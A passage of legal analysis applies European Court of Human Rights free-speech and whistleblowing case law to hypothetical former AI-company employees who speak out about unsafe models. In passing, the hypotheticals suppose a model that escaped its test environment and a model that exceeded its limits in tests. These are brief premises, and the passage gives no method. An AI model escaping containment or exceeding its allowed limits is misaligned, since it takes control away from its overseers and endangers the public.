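**The nature of the speech.** Herbai, a human resources expert at a bank, wrote about pay and tax for other specialists on a website he had started with a colleague. Hungary's Constitutional Court held that freedom of expression did not protect such professional material because it had no clear public link. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed, saying that free speech at work covers more than contributions to public debate. An interview about whether a company is endangering the public is much closer to the core of Article 10. In *Halet*, the European Court also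 repeated that companies "inevitably and knowingly" lay themselves open to scrutiny.

"Reckless" is an opinion, so he does not have to prove it as he would a fact, though he should be able to point to something that supports it, such as the company's published test results or announced schedule. The company's best reply is that listeners would assume he knew more than he said. If he told an interviewer that people would be terrified by what he had seen, a judge could reasonably treat this as a factual claim and ask what he meant.

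Factual allegations carry more risk. In *Rungainis v. Latvia* (2018), the chairman of a bank's supervisory board had to pay damages over comments to journalists about the alleged misappropriation of the bank's funds. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. A former AI employee who said that executives had falsified a safety test would be closer to *Rungainis* than to *Herbai*.

**Motive and damage.** Nothing in Case C suggests that he wants money or revenge. The Hungarian courts had held that Herbai's articles could endanger the bank's business. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that employers deserve some deference about what might disrupt working relations, but noted that neither the bank nor Hungary's highest ordinary court had tried to show how the articles could cause harm. The AI company would therefore need to explain how the interviews had harmed it or were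 likely to. If an investor withdrew, the company should be able to show that the interviews were the reason.

**The sanction.** EUR 200,000 is nearly eight times the penalty in *Boronyák*, and a court order to pay it could ruin someone with an ordinary salary. In *Hrachya Harutyunyan*, the applicant lost his flat and car because of an award against him, and the headnote to the European Court of Human Rights judgment describes the effect on him as disproportionate. If the company in the Paris case had paid the former employee EUR 200,000 for signing the clause, a judge could see an order to return that money as less of a punishment, although it would still deter him from speaking.

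The company's strongest argument is that the former employee signed the non-disparagement clause. A signature was also the company's strongest argument in *Boronyák*, but there the Hungarian courts had looked beyond the contract. In *Herbai*, they had decided the case on purely contractual grounds, and Hungary lost. A French judge who enforced the clause simply because the former employee had signed it would repeat that mistake.

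A promise never to criticise the company should also carry less weight than Boronyák's promise of confidentiality, but the Court does not appear to have decided how far someone can waive the right to express an opinion. This is one reason for only moderate confidence that the Court would find a violation. The other is that employees sometimes lose cases about ordinary workplace speech. In *Diego Nafria v. Spain* (2002), a bank employee lost after the bank dismissed him for criticising his employers in a letter that he also put on a noticeboard. In *Rubins v. Latvia* (2015), a university department head won after the university dismissed him for critical emails to its rector. The Court's registry does not treat either as a whistleblowing case. If French judges weighed free speech properly and reduced the award to a few thousand euros, the Court might find no violation.

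The former employee in Paris might not get the money back by winning in Strasbourg either. The European Court of Human Rights awarded Herbai EUR 10,000 for non-financial harm and EUR 4,800 for costs, but refused the EUR 29,478 he claimed for lost income. The former employee would gain much more by defeating the claim in France.

If he told an interviewer something nobody outside the company knew, such as that its latest model had escaped its test environment, he would be disclosing confidential information, and his case could fall into a different category. The court would then ask how he knew, whether he had checked the claim and whether he should have raised it elsewhere first. The public interest in his disclosure might be stronger, but he would also have more to prove.

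### What happens if one fact changes

Each of these changes leaves the other facts of the case as they were.

**No internal warning.** If the London researcher went to the journalist without telling her managers, the result would become uncertain. She could still rely on the exception in *Halet* for an employer's lawful and normal business, particularly if senior managers had openly decided to accept the risk. If the company had promised to investigate such reports and usually kept its promise, she would probably fail the channel criterion, as in *Bathellier*.

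Without the warnings, her case on the public interest would also be weaker, because she could not use them to prove that managers knew about the failures and carried on. A company that was never warned can say that it would have withdrawn the model, which makes its conduct look less reprehensible.

**An unverified result.** Suppose instead that the researcher relied on a colleague's message that the model exceeded its limits in 9 of 60 tests. She could have opened the full record in a few minutes but did not. The record shows that seven of the nine results were scoring errors, so the true rate is about 3%, not 15%. She would most likely lose, because her position would be very close to Gawlik's. Her two warnings to her managers would not make up for the mistake, since she would have made the same unchecked claim in both.

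The answer is less clear if she did not check the message but it turned out to be right. In *Gawlik* the information was wrong, so the Court did not decide what happens when an employee carelessly passes on accurate information. A judge might accept the summary as authentic but treat the carelessness as a weakness in her good faith. If the company had locked her out of the records and she told the journalist so, she could still win, because she would have done what the circumstances allowed.

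**Payment by a competitor.** If a rival company paid the researcher EUR 50,000 to give the same 12 pages to the journalist, she would probably lose, even though the public would learn the same information and the model would be just as dangerous. Because of the payment, her employer could argue, as in *Norman*, that the public interest was not her sole concern.

This result is fairly but not completely certain, because *Norman* involved selling information about a prison and does not establish that payment always removes all protection. If she had disclosed the information for free and the competitor had offered her a job six months later, the company would have much weaker evidence of her motive at the time of the disclosure.

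**A redacted release.** Redacting the files would help the Zurich engineer most. Suppose he reads them, selects the 40 that show how the model exceeded its limits, and removes the attack instructions and all user data. He would then publish only 1% of the original material and avoid most of the harm. His dismissal would become a close case, and his failure to warn anyone may decide it. A criminal conviction would probably violate Article 10 if the files showed that the company had ignored a serious danger.

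Removing the dangerous passages while still publishing all 4,000 files would help less. The users would be safe, but the company would lose commercial secrets that had nothing to do with the warning. He would probably still lose his challenge to the dismissal, though Switzerland would find it harder to justify a severe criminal sentence.

**A fine in place of dismissal.** Suppose the London company keeps the researcher but deducts GBP 1,000 from her pay under its disciplinary rules, and the British courts uphold the deduction. She would probably still win if the public interest outweighed the harm, since the European Court of Human Rights found against Luxembourg even though Halet's fine was small.

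The comparison is imperfect because Halet was criminally convicted and also lost his job. A small disciplinary deduction frightens colleagues less, so a violation is a little less certain here. It would be less certain still if the British judges had given careful reasons.

The same change would weaken the engineer's case. If his company had kept him on and a Swiss court had only fined him for releasing the attack instructions and user data, he would have lost his best argument, that the punishment was excessive.
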